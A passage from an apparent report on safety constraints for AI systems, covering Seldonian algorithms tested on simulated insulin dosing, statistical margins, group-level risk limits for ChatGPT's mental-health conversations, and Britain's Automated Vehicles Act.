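More recent work from York deals with the most capable general-purpose models. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise safety cases that rely mainly on tests at deployment. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout the design process, not because test flights didn't crash. Early decisions matter for ALARP because some of the cheapest measures, such as removing dangerous material from the training data, are available only before training. A test of the finished model can't show whether the developer considered them.

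Working methods may therefore become good practice sooner than particular techniques. Independent verification, records of failures and a new assessment after each retraining should remain useful when the model changes. Techniques will probably need regular review. HSE's withdrawn guidance expected major-hazard companies to adopt new technology unless they could clearly show gross disproportion, but adopting every new model would mean repeating the safety tests each time.

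The comparison can help decide how often to upgrade. Suppose a new model appears every quarter, each preventing £40,000 more harm a year than the last, and testing one costs £30,000. A company that upgrades once a year allows about £60,000 of avoidable harm a year. Upgrading every six months reduces that harm to £20,000 and adds £30,000 of testing, so the extra upgrade is compulsory even with a factor of 1. Upgrading quarterly would prevent the last £20,000 of harm but add another £60,000 of testing, so a company may refuse to do it if the factor is 2. If automated tests cut the cost of each round to £5,000, quarterly upgrades would become compulsory.

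## Insulin dosing: meeting a ceiling with high confidence

The delivery vehicle that reached its goal in 60.2% of 1,000 trials may have passed its 60% target by luck. A policy can also appear to meet a ceiling on harm by luck. The ceiling applies to the policy's true risk, the average harm it would cause over endless use, but training relies on an estimate from a limited number of runs.

Choosing among many policies makes the estimate less trustworthy, because an algorithm that searches for low measured harm tends to find policies that were lucky in testing. Suppose an engineer runs each of 100 policies 500 times against a ceiling of 5%, and every policy has a true harm rate of 6%. About 20 of them will appear to meet the ceiling, and the luckiest will probably show harm in only about 3.5% of its runs.

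### Choosing on some of the data and testing on the rest

Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), proposed a way to allow for this. The user states a limit on some undesirable behaviour and a failure probability δ, and the designer has to build an algorithm that satisfies

Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the data, a is the algorithm and a(D) is the policy it produces from D. The function g measures how far a policy exceeds the limit, so for a ceiling of 0.05 it is the true cost minus 0.05. Thomas and colleagues call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*.

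Their usual design splits the data in two. The algorithm uses the first part to choose a single candidate, a policy that should earn a high reward and pass a safety test. It then uses the second part to run the test, which calculates an upper bound on the candidate's true cost. If the bound is within the limit, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise, it returns "no solution found". Luck in the first part can't help the candidate pass, because the test uses only data that played no role in choosing it.

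UMass' *AI Safety*, a plain-language guide from the same research group, explains that the method doesn't require certainty because an algorithm that had to be certain could never act. δ caps how often random variation in the data may lead the algorithm to return a policy that breaks the limit, which is different from a patient's chance of harm on a given day.

Runs that end in "no solution found" also count as successes. An algorithm that found no solution on 96 of 100 data sets and returned an unsafe policy on the other four would satisfy the formula at δ = 0.05, although every policy it returned was unsafe. If an algorithm rarely finds a solution, the fact that it returned a policy is therefore weak evidence that the policy is safe.

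### A simulated patient

People with type 1 diabetes produce too little insulin, and many inject it before meals. Too small a dose leaves blood sugar high, which does damage over the years. Too large a dose can push it low enough to cause confusion, coma or death. Thomas and colleagues tested their method on a simple dose calculator:

dose = carbohydrate in the meal ÷ CR + (blood sugar − target) ÷ CF

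CR and CF are settings that a doctor adjusts for each patient. For a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate and blood sugar 50 units above target, a CR of 10 and a CF of 12.5 give a dose of 10 units, while a CR of 8.5 and a CF of 10 give about 12. The first pair was nearly ideal for the simulated patient in the main experiment, but the second often lowered the patient's blood sugar too far.

The patient, "adult#003", came from a metabolic simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials. An imaginary doctor proposed a range for each setting, and the calculator used a random pair from those ranges each day. The algorithm could replace the doctor's ranges with one of 27 narrower options. Its reward penalised both high and low blood sugar, with low readings counting twice as much as equally high ones. The constraint was that low blood sugar must not become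 more common than under the doctor's ranges, with δ set at 0.05. Because there were so few options, the algorithm tested all 27 on the same records instead of splitting its data, and held each one to a stricter standard to compensate.

In 200 trials, the Seldonian algorithm never made low blood sugar more prevalent. It began changing the treatment after about a month of data, and with about five months it did so in every trial. A comparison algorithm with the same reward but no constraint often made low blood sugar worse when it had little data. The comparison algorithm became reliable at about 75 days, about when the Seldonian algorithm began to find solutions frequently, so the guarantee caused little delay. Thomas and colleagues then tried ten simulated adults and several definitions of harm, and the failure rate stayed well below 5%.

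The experiment limited low blood sugar to its level under the patient's existing treatment, however dangerous that level was. Like the rule against letting an agent's cost rise above a level it has already achieved, this limit doesn't require any reduction. The reward, not the limit, made low blood sugar rarer. High blood sugar became slightly more common, which the limit allowed. When Thomas and colleagues constrained high blood sugar instead, each of the 27 options either broke the limit or lowered the reward, and the algorithm found no solution in any trial.

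A later tutorial, the Seldonian Toolkit's *Seldonian reinforcement learning for safe diabetes treatment*, comes closer to a fixed ceiling. It used a different simulator and patient, split the data in half and gave the algorithm a numerical threshold. The algorithm never broke the constraint. It found its first solutions with about 15 days of data but needed about 1,000 days to find one every time, and a real patient's metabolism could change in that time. The threshold was calculated from 5,000 simulated days (nearly 14 years) of the original treatment, more data than any doctor would have.

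### The margin below the ceiling

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, shows how much room a policy needs below its ceiling. If each cost lies between 0 and 1 and the n test runs are independent, then with probability at least 1 − δ

true mean ≤ measured mean + √( ln(1/δ) ÷ 2n )

With 10,000 runs and 95% confidence, the added margin is √(3.00 ÷ 20,000), or about 0.012. A policy with a ceiling of 0.05 therefore needs a measured mean of at most 0.038. Other amounts of data give these results:

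| Test runs | Margin | Highest measured mean that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.122 | none |
| 1,000 | 0.039 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.038 |
| 100,000 | 0.004 | 0.046 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.049 |

With fewer than 600 runs, even a policy that never caused any harm would fail.

More data shrinks the margin, so a policy that uses its full allowance may become more dangerous. Suppose each run either harms someone or doesn't, and the system runs a million times a year. If the measured harm rates are accurate, a policy that barely passes with 10,000 test runs harms someone in about 38,000 runs a year, and one that barely passes with a million test runs does so in about 49,000. Where more harm brings more reward, a Seldonian algorithm will tend to choose a more harmful policy as the data grow, because it searches for the highest reward that is likely to pass.

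This is partly defensible, because the margin protects people against a mistaken estimate, and they need less of that protection when the estimate is better. Finding that the hazard was smaller would have justified weaker controls, but the company has only learned how close to the ceiling it can go. A British operator who had been running at 0.038 could not justify going back up to 0.049 by pointing to better measurements.

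Statistical caution therefore does not replace a duty to reduce risk. An engineer who wants both can keep the confidence test for the ceiling and also penalize each unit of harm below it, as in the Safety Gym example. The engineer could also make 0.038 the new ceiling once a policy has achieved it.

The size of the margin also depends on the statistical method. Student's t-test, which Thomas and colleagues used for insulin, accounts for how much the harm varies. For yes-or-no harms and 10,000 runs, it would pass a measured mean of up to about 0.0465, so switching to Hoeffding's inequality would cut the permitted harm by nearly a fifth. The t-test is only approximate, but it needs much less data. In a made-up example about predicting job applicants' abilities, Thomas and colleagues' strict algorithm needed about 300,000 past applicants to find a solution more than half the time, while the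 approximate version needed about 10,000. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) describes a roughly tenfold reduction in the data needed with another approximate method.

### Several ceilings and repeated tests

If five ceilings, such as the levels of a criterion line, are each tested at 95% confidence, the chance of wrongly passing at least one could reach 25%. The usual remedy is to divide δ by the number of tests, which keeps that chance within 5%. For five ceilings and 10,000 runs, this raises the Hoeffding margin only slightly, from 0.012 to 0.015.

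Repeating the process after each update has the same effect. Thomas and colleagues note that running the algorithm k times can raise the total chance of returning an unsafe policy to kδ. A company that upgrades its model every quarter for five years runs 20 tests, and at δ = 0.05 the bound reaches 100%. The true chance may be much lower, but the guarantee no longer limits the chance of at least one unsafe release. The company could divide δ by 20, or use methods that stay valid however many times it tests. It also has to count failed attempts, because an engineer who keeps testing new candidates on the same data until one passes may select a policy that passed by luck.

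### Records from a different policy

Trying a new policy to measure its harm may be too dangerous, so engineers often estimate the harm from records of an old one. This was fairly easy in the insulin experiment because each of the 27 options covered a quarter of the doctor's original range. The algorithm could estimate an option's harm from the days when the random settings fell inside that option's range. Five months of records gave about 38 such days for each option, and a rough model of the patient helped reduce the noise in the estimates.

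Policies that make many decisions in each run are harder to judge. The usual method, importance sampling, weights each recorded run by the new policy's probability of taking the recorded actions divided by the old policy's. If the new policy is twice as likely to take the recorded action at each of ten steps, the run gets a weight of 2^10, or 1,024. A few such runs can dominate the average. *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) gives these extreme values as one reason confidence bounds are hard to estimate. Hoeffding's margin grows in proportion to the largest possible value, so with 10,000 runs and weights up to 1,024 it would be about 12.5, far too wide to show that a policy meets a ceiling of 0.05.

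Old records also can't show what happens after actions the old policy never took. Somebody has to try those actions first, which exposes people to risk before any guarantee applies. The imaginary doctor's range included settings that caused frequent low blood sugar, and the patient had to use them so the data could be collected.

### Harm too rare to appear in the test

If n independent runs cause no harm, the 95% upper bound on the chance of harm per run is about 3/n. Showing that a vehicle meets the per-trip version of HSE's public ceiling, about 1 in 8.4 million, would therefore take about 25 million trips without a death. Showing it with the same confidence using Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't give a tighter bound when harm is rare, would take more than 100 trillion.

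The t-test has the opposite fault. If no test run causes harm, the measured variation is zero and so is the margin. A vehicle could then pass after ten uneventful trips. For rare yes-or-no harms, an exact bound like the 3/n rule is much safer than this approximation.

More informative measurements can reduce the data needed. In the insulin experiment, the algorithm needed less data when the constraint scored every reading under the target by how low it was than when it counted only the time below a fixed blood-sugar level. Engineers can use near misses in the same way for vehicles, as long as near misses predict serious accidents well.

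### Drift after deployment

All these bounds assume that the system will face the same conditions in use as in the test. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested eight common safe-learning algorithms on simulated diabetes patients. Policies that kept the training patients within safe limits frequently broke those limits on new patients, across types of diabetes, age groups and families of algorithms. More data from the original patients would have narrowed the margin but not corrected this error.

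If engineers know how conditions will differ, they can adjust the test. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) describes a Seldonian method for a population whose make-up changes. The user supplies the expected proportions, or a range for each, and the algorithm returns a model only if it passes the test for that population.

The same arithmetic works for weather. Suppose a delivery robot causes harm on 2% of dry runs and 8% of icy ones. If a tenth of the test runs are icy, its average harm rate is 2.6%, under a ceiling of 5%. If 60% of runs in its first winter are icy, the average rises to 5.6%. An engineer who allowed for that much ice would have rejected the robot or kept it indoors on icy days. But this adjustment would not help if the tyres wore down and icy runs became more dangerous.

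### Language models and other recent work

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, applied the method to small language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. They used people's preferences to train one model to score how helpful an answer is and another to score how harmful it is. They then trained each language model to be helpful while keeping its average harm score under a threshold. During training, the algorithm added a safety margin to the measured average so that the finished model would be likely to pass a final test on separate prompts. The algorithm returned the model only if it passed this test.

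With δ at 0.1, none of 30 trials produced an unsafe model. That is barely enough to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10%, even assuming the trials were independent. Every candidate passed the final test, so the experiment did not show whether the test would catch an unsafe one.

In another experiment, Chittepu and colleagues tried five thresholds, from 0 to a much stricter −12. Their method met all five, while an earlier method without the extra margin met the three loosest but missed −9 and −12. They ran each comparison only once, so chance may have affected the results.

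Their extra caution did not seem to make the model less useful. When GPT-4 compared answers to 100 new prompts, it judged the new method's answer more helpful 55 times and the earlier method's 30 times, with 15 ties. It also preferred the new method on harmlessness, by 46 to 29. If these judgements are right, the earlier method had left out a safety improvement that would not have reduced helpfulness, much like the Safety Gym agents that stopped at 25.

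The guarantee covers the average score from the harm model, and that model can be wrong. If it gives a dangerous answer a low score, the test will miss the danger however many prompts the engineers use. The average can also stay below the threshold even if a few answers are very harmful. And the guarantee assumes that users' prompts don't change after release, but people who want harmful answers will look for wording that works.

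*SMC-ES* (2026) trains controllers so that, with confidence 1 − δ, the chance that the controller breaks a safety rule or earns less than a stated minimum reward in a random scenario is at most ε. For harms that should almost never happen, this is a more suitable guarantee than a limit on average cost. For one controller chosen in advance, 299 random scenarios without a failure would be enough to show with 95% confidence that its chance of failure is below 1%.

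*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) can regulate a policy that somebody else has already trained. It limits the average loss over all the data sets an engineer might have drawn. An average limit of 0.05 would allow a method that produces a policy with a loss of 0.02 nine times out of ten and 0.30 the tenth time. A Seldonian test at 95% confidence would not allow that method, but it puts no limit on how bad the remaining 5% of cases can be.

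### What regulators do about uncertain estimates

HSE treats different kinds of uncertainty differently. For sparse or noisy data, it points to confidence limits and to sensitivity analysis, which shows how much the result changes when an input changes. A Seldonian test is a good tool for this kind of uncertainty.

More data can't settle whether a model is right. HSE gives the example of a model of how a crack grows in a pressure vessel. For such models, HSE relies on peer review and on testing rival explanations, or on expert judgement if such tests are impossible. In the insulin experiment, a million simulated days would reduce the margin almost to nothing but wouldn't show whether a real patient responds like the simulated one.

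HSE treats ignorance, meaning hazards that nobody has identified, as a separate problem. It responds by involving people from many disciplines and publishing its thinking early so that others can challenge it. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot prevent behaviour that the user never considered.

When there is good reason to fear serious harm but too little knowledge to estimate it, HSE works from credible scenarios, which range from the most likely bad outcome to the worst possible one. For instance, it may assume that a suspected carcinogen does cause cancer, and impose strict controls. An engineer could likewise assume that a glucose sensor will sometimes give a false reading, and cap every insulin dose in advance.

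HSE also warns that accident records from a short period can miss important kinds of accident, while those from a long period can include accidents that developed differently or date from older technology. A company that adds ten years of old records to reach a million samples gets a smaller margin from the formula, but its estimate may be worse.

### "No solution found" as a regulatory decision

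The closest equivalent to "no solution found" is a regulator's refusal to approve a new plant or modification because the operator has not shown it is safe. The burden of proof is on whoever wants the change, and the refusal does not mean the regulator has found the change dangerous. By contrast, HSE cited a specific design flaw when it said it would not license the type of reactor used at Chernobyl.

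A regulator would normally explain a refusal. Thomas and colleagues list this kind of explanation as an unsolved problem for their algorithms, which don't indicate whether there was too little data or the limit was impossible to meet. When they constrained high blood sugar, the algorithm returned the same result with a few days of data as with a year. The researchers had to check all 27 options themselves to learn that none would meet the limit.

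The safe response for a new activity is usually not to start, but with an existing one, something has to continue in the meantime. Thomas and colleagues keep the doctor's current treatment, and Chittepu and colleagues suggest the user might go back to the base model. Both define "no solution found" as safe, although nobody has tested the fallback against the limit. In Britain, the operator of an old plant with an unacceptable risk would normally have to reduce that risk or shut the plant down, even if the proposed replacement had failed a test.

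Keeping the current policy can also delay a safety improvement. Suppose a new insulin setting would probably halve a patient's episodes of low blood sugar, but two weeks of data can't show with 95% confidence that it is no worse than the old one. The algorithm keeps the old setting. Under HSE's precautionary approach, by contrast, a lack of certainty is not a reason to put off preventive action. Under ALARP, a cheap measure that was 80% likely to help, and unlikely to do much harm if it didn't, could be compulsory long before it passed the 95% confidence test.

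## A chat assistant with hundreds of millions of users: individual limits and population averages

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users of ChatGPT, the company's chat assistant, may be in a mental health crisis or unusually attached to it:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
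| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Even small shares of so many users amount to large numbers of people. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reports more than 900 million users a week but gives no new shares. If the shares had not changed, about 630,000 people a week would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 1.35 million signs of suicidal planning. Some people belong to more than one category, so the rows can't be added together.

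These figures measure exposure, not harm that ChatGPT caused. Someone who describes a suicide plan is counted whether the reply made things worse, made no difference or persuaded them to call a friend. The share could even rise because the assistant became more helpful and more people in distress turned to it.

The definitions also limit how readers can use the numbers. In the suicide row, the user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. Both figures are weekly shares, whereas HSE's risk limits are yearly. Over a year, the share of users showing signs of suicidal planning or intent would be 0.15% if the same people appeared every week, but 7.8% if different people appeared each week.

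OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially, and that it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases. Suppose 0.05% of users had symptoms of psychosis or mania, and the detector caught 80% of them but also flagged 0.03% of users by mistake. It would flag 0.07% of users in total, which matches the published figure, but three in seven of those flagged would not have these symptoms.

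### Whose risk counts

HSE's limit for the public, a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year, applies to individuals, so somebody has to decide which individual to assess. HSE uses a "hypothetical person" in a fixed relation to the hazard, such as the person most exposed to it, because assessing every real person would take too long and the assessment often has to happen before anyone is exposed.

Assessors almost always need more than one hypothetical person. For a nuclear site, they imagine a child who never leaves the nearest house, someone who eats the largest plausible amount of the local food most affected by the site's discharges, and someone who stands in the worst spot throughout an accident, in the worst weather. Employers must then check that real people fit the assumptions. If a warning depends on colour and a worker is colour-blind, the employer must adapt the warning.

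For a chat assistant, one hypothetical person might be a 19-year-old in a first episode of psychosis who lives alone and talks to it for five hours a night. "AI psychosis" is an informal name for psychosis in which a chatbot seems to have reinforced someone's delusions. *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 61% of such cases at one large medical centre involved first-episode patients. This figure helps in choosing the hypothetical person, but estimating their risk would also require knowing how many first-episode patients use chatbots without coming to harm.

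HSE's ceiling applies here only by analogy, because HSE meant it for people who have a risk imposed on them, whereas people choose to use ChatGPT. That difference matters less for someone whose illness affects their judgement.

Protecting one group can endanger another. If a factory stores a chemical in drums instead of a large tank, its neighbours are safer, but the workers who change the drums are at more risk. This extra risk counts against the measure, as with the monitor that stops a robot in the road. HSE's withdrawn guidance also required inspectors to judge the risks to workers and to the public separately, so a low total risk could not justify neglecting either group. ONR still expects nuclear operators to consider each group exposed and any new risks that a safety measure creates.

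Suppose a company made its assistant end every conversation that showed signs of a crisis and give the user a helpline number. The company would have to count both the people this could protect from harmful replies and the people it would cut off from a conversation that was keeping them calm.

A chatbot company might not have to count users who left for a less careful rival. HSE does not expect a railway operator to consider whether higher fares would push passengers into cars, which are more dangerous, because the operator can't control that choice. This is a sensible limit on one company's duty, but every chatbot company could then satisfy the rule by turning away the same vulnerable people.

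### A safe average with 1,000 people over the limit

An invented example shows what an average can hide. Suppose an assistant has a million users. For 1,000 of them, it adds a 5 in 10,000 chance of death each year, and for the other 999,000 it adds 5 in 10 million:

1,000 × 0.0005 + 999,000 × 0.0000005 = 0.5 + 0.4995 ≈ 1 death a year

The average risk is therefore about 1 in a million, HSE's boundary for a broadly acceptable risk. Yet 1,000 people face a risk five times the ceiling for the public, and they account for half the expected deaths. This assistant would meet a training budget of one expected death per million users.

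OpenAI's message figures show the same dilution in a real system. Messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania make up 0.01% of all messages. If ChatGPT went from answering all of them well to answering all of them badly, the overall share of good answers would fall by only 0.01 percentage points. A random sample of a million messages would contain about 100 such messages, so training on ordinary traffic would include few examples of the conversations where a bad answer could do the most damage.

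### Limits for groups and for individuals

Let w_g be the share of users in group g, and r_g(π) the average yearly risk that policy π adds for a person in that group. An average budget requires

Σ w_g × r_g(π) ≤ d

A separate limit for each group requires

r_g(π) ≤ d_g for every group g

Under the average budget, the training algorithm multiplies each group's risk by λ × w_g, so a group with 0.1% of the users gets a thousandth of the weight. If the group has its own limit, it also has its own multiplier, which rises until the policy meets the limit, however small the group is. In the example, a limit of 1 in 10,000 would require the policy to cut the 1,000 users' risk by 80%. Limits can also differ between groups, as HSE's do for workers and the public.

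Another option is to make the worst-off group as safe as possible:

minimise the largest r_g(π)

Unlike a fixed limit, this rule rewards improvement at any level of risk, but only for the group at highest risk. Suppose the 1,000 users' risk can't go below 3 in 10,000. The rule then gives the same rank to leaving everyone else at 5 in 10 million and raising everyone else to 3 in 10,000, although deaths would rise from about 0.8 to 300 a year. An engineer who used this rule would also have to consider total harm, at least to break ties.

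A third approach avoids groups and limits how many individuals are above a threshold t:

share of users whose own risk exceeds t ≤ ε

With t at 1 in 10,000 and ε at 0.1%, the example passes, and it would still pass if those 1,000 people each faced a 1 in 10 chance of death. A limit on the average risk of the most exposed 0.1% of users would make that case fail. HSE's use of a hypothetical person is closer to setting ε at zero, since nobody with a realistic way of life should face a risk above the ceiling.

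OpenAI's own tests illustrate why it helps to keep groups apart, although they sort conversations by subject rather than people by risk. The company trained an updated version of GPT-5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, on guides that describe good and bad replies in each kind of conversation. It then scored the old and new versions on more than 1,000 difficult conversations of each type:

| Type of conversation | Acceptable replies, old version | Acceptable replies, new version |
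|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | 27% | 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% |

The old version's 51% average hides how badly it did on psychosis and mania. The new version improved most where the old one was weakest. Training under separate limits would tend to produce this pattern, though OpenAI did not report using such limits. An automated grader produced these scores, and the three sets may not be equally difficult. OpenAI chose the conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, so the scores don't show how often ordinary users get them.

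Clinicians found a smaller improvement when they compared the new version with an older model, GPT-4o; undesired replies fell by 39% to 52%, depending on the subject. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so the definition of a bad reply is itself uncertain. None of these tests measured what happened to users afterwards.

### Finding the people at risk

A group limit depends on knowing who is in the group. Suppose the company in the example builds a detector that finds 800 of the 1,000 high-risk users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

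| Group | People | Truly at high risk | Average yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,790 | 800 | about 1 in 27,000 |
| Not flagged | 989,210 | 200 | about 6 in 10 million |

Both groups are now under the public ceiling, although the same 1,000 people still face five times that level. False alarms have added lower-risk users to the flagged group, so its limit again applies only to an average. If the company knew the detector's error rates, it could correct for this by setting the limit for flagged users at about 8 in a million. That still wouldn't protect the 200 people the detector missed.

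Age should be one of the easier traits to detect. In August 2026, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, which turns on if users give an age under 18 or the system judges that they may be under 18. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teens* describes separate protections for subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American non-profit Common Sense Media, pointed out that nobody outside the company knows how well the system identifies teenagers who are logged out or give a false age. In *What We Still Need to Know About the New ChatGPT for Teens*, the Institute also asks how often the system fails to alert parents.

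The Youth AI Safety Institute then tested the alerts on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on these accounts, and no alerts arrived. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, OpenAI replied that linking accounts and turning on the alerts can take hours, so most of the tests may have finished too early. The institute answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that alerts came only on accounts with several weeks of sensitive conversations.

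If the alerts had been active and worked even half the time, the chance of 13 independent tests all failing would be only about 1 in 8,000. The tests were not fully independent, though, because one delay could have affected many of them. OpenAI's explanation may account for some of the missing alerts, but a delay of hours is itself a serious weakness when a teenager is in crisis.

Better detection also means learning more about people's health. A company that labels a user as possibly psychotic holds very sensitive information, and users who fear the label may hide their symptoms. OpenAI alerts parents only in limited high-risk situations and restricts what it shares with them. In February 2026 it planned to let adults name a trusted contact, which would give users control but wouldn't help those who never name one.

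An assistant could instead respond to signs in the current conversation and keep no record afterwards. This protects privacy, but the company can't add up one person's exposure over a year. It could still publish totals for a whole group without keeping a profile of each member.

The company would not need to detect vulnerable users if it treated everyone as vulnerable. HSE applies many controls this way. For example, a machine needs a guard however briefly anyone uses it. Suppose extra caution costs £1 per user a year in lost business, cuts high-risk users' risk from 5 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, and does not reduce anyone else's. Applying it to the flagged users would cost £10,790 and prevent 0.32 deaths a year, or about £34,000 per death prevented.

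Extending the caution to everyone else would cost another £989,210 and protect the 200 people the detector missed. It would prevent 0.08 deaths, at about £12.4 million each, or 6.2 times the £2 million value of preventing a death. The company could refuse if the disproportion factor were 3, but those 200 people are above the ceiling, where the factor is at least 10 by HSE's rule of thumb. The company would therefore have to extend the caution to everyone or find a better detector.

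### Heavy users and small groups

As with vehicle trips, the yearly ceiling allows less risk per conversation the more conversations someone has. At one conversation a day the limit would be 1 in 3.65 million, and at 20 a day it would be 1 in 73 million. A policy can therefore meet the limit for most users while exposing the heaviest users to twenty times the allowed risk.

In its first report on teenagers, in October 2026, OpenAI said that they used ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day on average and that fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours continuously. The average is reassuring about a typical teenager, but 2% of every million is 20,000 people. Someone who uses the assistant for three hours every day has twelve times the exposure of someone who uses it for 15 minutes. The risk could be more than twelve times as high if replies get worse in long conversations. OpenAI has been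 working on this problem and estimates that its October 2025 models stayed over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations.

One way to limit exposure is to remind people to take a break. OpenAI reported that nearly half of the teenagers who saw a reminder paused or ended the conversation within five minutes. Without a comparison group, the figure doesn't show how many stopped because of the reminder, since some would have stopped anyway.

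Risk estimates are less certain for small groups. In the example, the 1,000 high-risk users would have no deaths in about 61% of years, even though their risk is five times the ceiling. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk for a group of this size was below the ceiling would take about 30 years without a death.

A larger service would collect data faster. With 900 million users and the same proportions, the high-risk group would contain 900,000 people, who would provide as much data in 12 days as the smaller group would in 30 years. But dividing them by ten yes-or-no traits, such as whether they live alone, would create 1,024 groups averaging fewer than 900 people each. The company would need to combine data from similar groups, which could hide the differences it was looking for.

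Even in a large group, it is hard to tell whether the assistant causes deaths, because people in crisis have a higher risk of death whether or not they use a chatbot. Suppose their risk is 50 in 10,000 a year without the assistant and 55 in 10,000 with it. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting that difference would need about 330,000 people in each arm for a year. A company could not ethically expose people to a version it believed was more dangerous, but it could compare two versions if it had good reason to be unsure which was safer.

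In February 2026, OpenAI reported that a California court had combined mental health lawsuits over ChatGPT into one proceeding. Those cases may show much about what happened to particular people, but they can't establish a rate of harm because they don't include the people whom the assistant helped or left unaffected.

### The case for counting total harm

Limiting risk to the most exposed people can lead to more deaths among other users. Suppose the company in the example can afford only one of two measures. The first cuts the 1,000 high-risk users' risk from 5 to 1 in 10,000, which prevents 0.4 deaths a year. The second cuts everyone else's risk by 90%, which prevents about 0.45. A company that minimised total harm would choose the second and leave the 1,000 users at five times the ceiling. With 100 million users in the same proportions, choosing the first measure would lead to about five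 more deaths a year than choosing the second.

This is a serious objection, because the people whom the second measure would save are just as real, even though nobody can identify them in advance. HSE acknowledges a related problem, which is that rules guaranteeing everyone a certain level of protection can lead regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases and spend far too much as a result. An assessor can always imagine a more vulnerable chatbot user, such as one who talks to it for 20 hours a day and obeys every suggestion. No useful assistant would be safe enough for that person. HSE's nuclear assessments avoid this kind of problem by using the highest realistic exposure.

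A strict limit might also lead the company to exclude the group. Safety law has precedents for this, such as the ban on employing under-18s in lead smelting, and the Youth AI Safety Institute wants OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it is safe for them. Exclusion makes sense if people lose little by it. If an assistant helps more people in the group through a crisis than it harms, excluding the group would bring the measured risk to zero but increase deaths.

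But minimising total deaths would allow a company to expose one person to almost certain death if that saved two others. The 1,000 users in the example bear a thousand times as much risk as everyone else, and nothing suggests that they get a thousand times the benefit.

HSE combines the two approaches by giving individual limits priority over its comparison of costs and benefits. Even in that comparison, the most exposed people get some priority because the disproportion factor rises with risk. Suppose the two measures each cost £1.5 million a year, which is about 1.9 times the benefit of the first and 1.7 times the benefit of the second. With a factor of 10 for the high-risk users and 1 for everyone else, the company must adopt the first measure but may refuse the second. If the factor for low risks is 2, it must adopt both, even if it can afford only one, because ONR does not consider a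 company's ability to pay.

An engineer could write this into training by giving each group a ceiling and subtracting a price for the harm below it:

maximise J_R(π) − v × Σ w_g × F_g × r_g(π)

subject to r_g(π) ≤ d_g for every group g

Here J_R(π) is the average reward per user, v is the value of preventing a death in units of reward, and F_g is the disproportion factor for group g, which rises with the group's risk. If F_g were the same for everyone, the penalty would depend only on total harm, and only the ceilings would give the most exposed people priority. The result still depends on the detector, because a high-risk user it misses gets the lower factor and looser protection meant for everyone else.

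## Self-driving vehicles in Britain: a duty on the company, not an objective for the machine

An engineer can write limits on harm and penalties for it into a training objective, but nobody can fine or prosecute the trained policy. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead makes a company answerable for how a self-driving vehicle behaves. Under Part 1 of the Act, which was not yet in force in June 2026, the transport secretary may authorise a vehicle only if it passes a "self-driving test", which requires that it can travel safely and legally with nobody controlling it or watching the road in case they need to step in. The result can depend on place and conditions, so a vehicle might pass for dry motorways but fail for city streets.

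"Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and a Statement of Safety Principles will describe that standard. The minister must write it with the aim that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that Britain's roads will be safer with them than without them. Parliament must approve the first version before the minister can authorise any vehicle.

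Every authorised vehicle needs an "authorised self-driving entity", normally a company, with general responsibility for making sure the vehicle continues to pass the test. The company must be competent, of good repute and financially sound. In the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), financial soundness includes being able to pay for software updates throughout the vehicle's life. If nobody on board needs to be ready to take over, a licensed operator must also deal with problems during the journey.

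After an incident, the minister can suspend an authorisation on suspicion alone while investigating, and can withdraw it once satisfied that there are grounds. A single traffic infraction is sufficient grounds, although passing the test only requires an acceptably low risk of committing one. The minister can also order the company to change something, compensate road users or pay a fine. Separate inspectors will look for the causes of incidents without assigning blame, as inspectors already do for air and rail accidents.

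The company commits a crime if it withholds safety information it has to provide, or gives false information. A senior manager who agrees to this also commits the offence and can go to prison for up to five years. The maximum is 14 years if accurate information would have revealed a danger that later killed or seriously injured someone.

In this part of the Act, the words "reasonably practicable" limit what the minister must achieve when setting requirements for companies. The company's duty is to keep the vehicle above a threshold. If a vehicle is comfortably above it and a £50 part would make it safer still, the Act itself doesn't require the company to fit the part, though the minister could make this a condition of authorisation. In that respect the Act works like a cost budget. The 1974 Act's duty to the public should still apply to a company that runs vehicles as a business, but HSE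 usually leaves traffic collisions to the police.

### The draft principles of June 2026

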